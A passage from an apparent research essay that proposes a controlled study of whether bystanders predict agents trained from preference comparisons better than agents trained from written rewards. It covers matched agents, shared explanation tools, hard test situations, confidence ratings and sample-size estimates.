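Only 97 people saw the explanations trained on preferences, and the conditions did not all run at the same time, but the difference in accuracy is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A more important limitation is that these explanations were about texts, not an agent's behaviour. Researchers could adapt the method by running an agent in new situations to see what it does, then rewarding explanations that help people predict its behaviour.

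### What a decisive test would look like

None of these experiments measured whether people understand an agent trained from comparisons better than one trained from a written reward. Researchers could test this with existing methods. The task might be crossing the room or driving on a motorway, where several styles of behaviour are reasonable. Researchers would train several agents from comparisons and several from a written reward, because a single agent might happen to be unusually easy to predict.

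The agents should perform equally well on measures such as arrival time, collisions and distance from people. But a robot that always passes people on the left is easier to predict than one that alternates sides, even if both are equally quick and safe. One group of participants should therefore watch the agents without explanations. If this group predicts the comparison-trained agents better, the behaviour itself is easier to understand. If the advantage appears only in groups that see explanations, it must come from what the explanations contain.

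The explanation tools should be the same for both kinds of agent. Reward bars would require both objectives to be weighted sums of the same named features. Otherwise, researchers might compare a short formula with a neural network and mistake the difference in readability for an effect of preferences. A further condition could show people information specific to each method, either the comparisons behind a fitted weight or the designer's written reasons for choosing one.

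Most participants should be bystanders who neither made the comparisons nor wrote the reward. A separate group of teachers, who do make comparisons, could show how much of any advantage comes from having been asked for their preferences. No participant should state a preference and then watch the robot ignore it.

The main measure can follow *RACCER* (2023), in which participants studied an agent in 10 states and then predicted its action in 10 test states without seeing explanations. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also asked for predictions, and collected satisfaction ratings in a separate part of the study. The decisive test should also keep predictions and satisfaction ratings separate.

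The test situations should be hard to predict without understanding the agent. If a chair blocks the only path on the right, anyone can predict that the robot will go left, so a correct answer doesn't show how well they understand it. It would be better to put the agent's priorities in conflict, for instance by making the robot travel 15 seconds longer to stay clear of the person. Some situations should also differ from anything in training, such as a slippery floor, because a fitted utility is most likely to be wrong there. People who have never seen the agent should answer the same questions, to measure how well people can predict its behaviour from common sense alone. Participants should also state how confident they are, because an explanation that makes people confident in wrong predictions is worse than no explanation.

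The study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 350 independent predictions per group. One person's predictions are not independent, so if each person made 10, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, each group would need almost 70 people.

If bystanders predicted the comparison-trained agents better under these conditions, that would be direct evidence that preferences make behaviour easier to understand. Bystanders might instead predict both kinds of agent equally well when the objectives were readable, and predict the comparison-trained agents less well only when a neural network replaced the weighted sum. That would mean readability matters more than where the objective came from.
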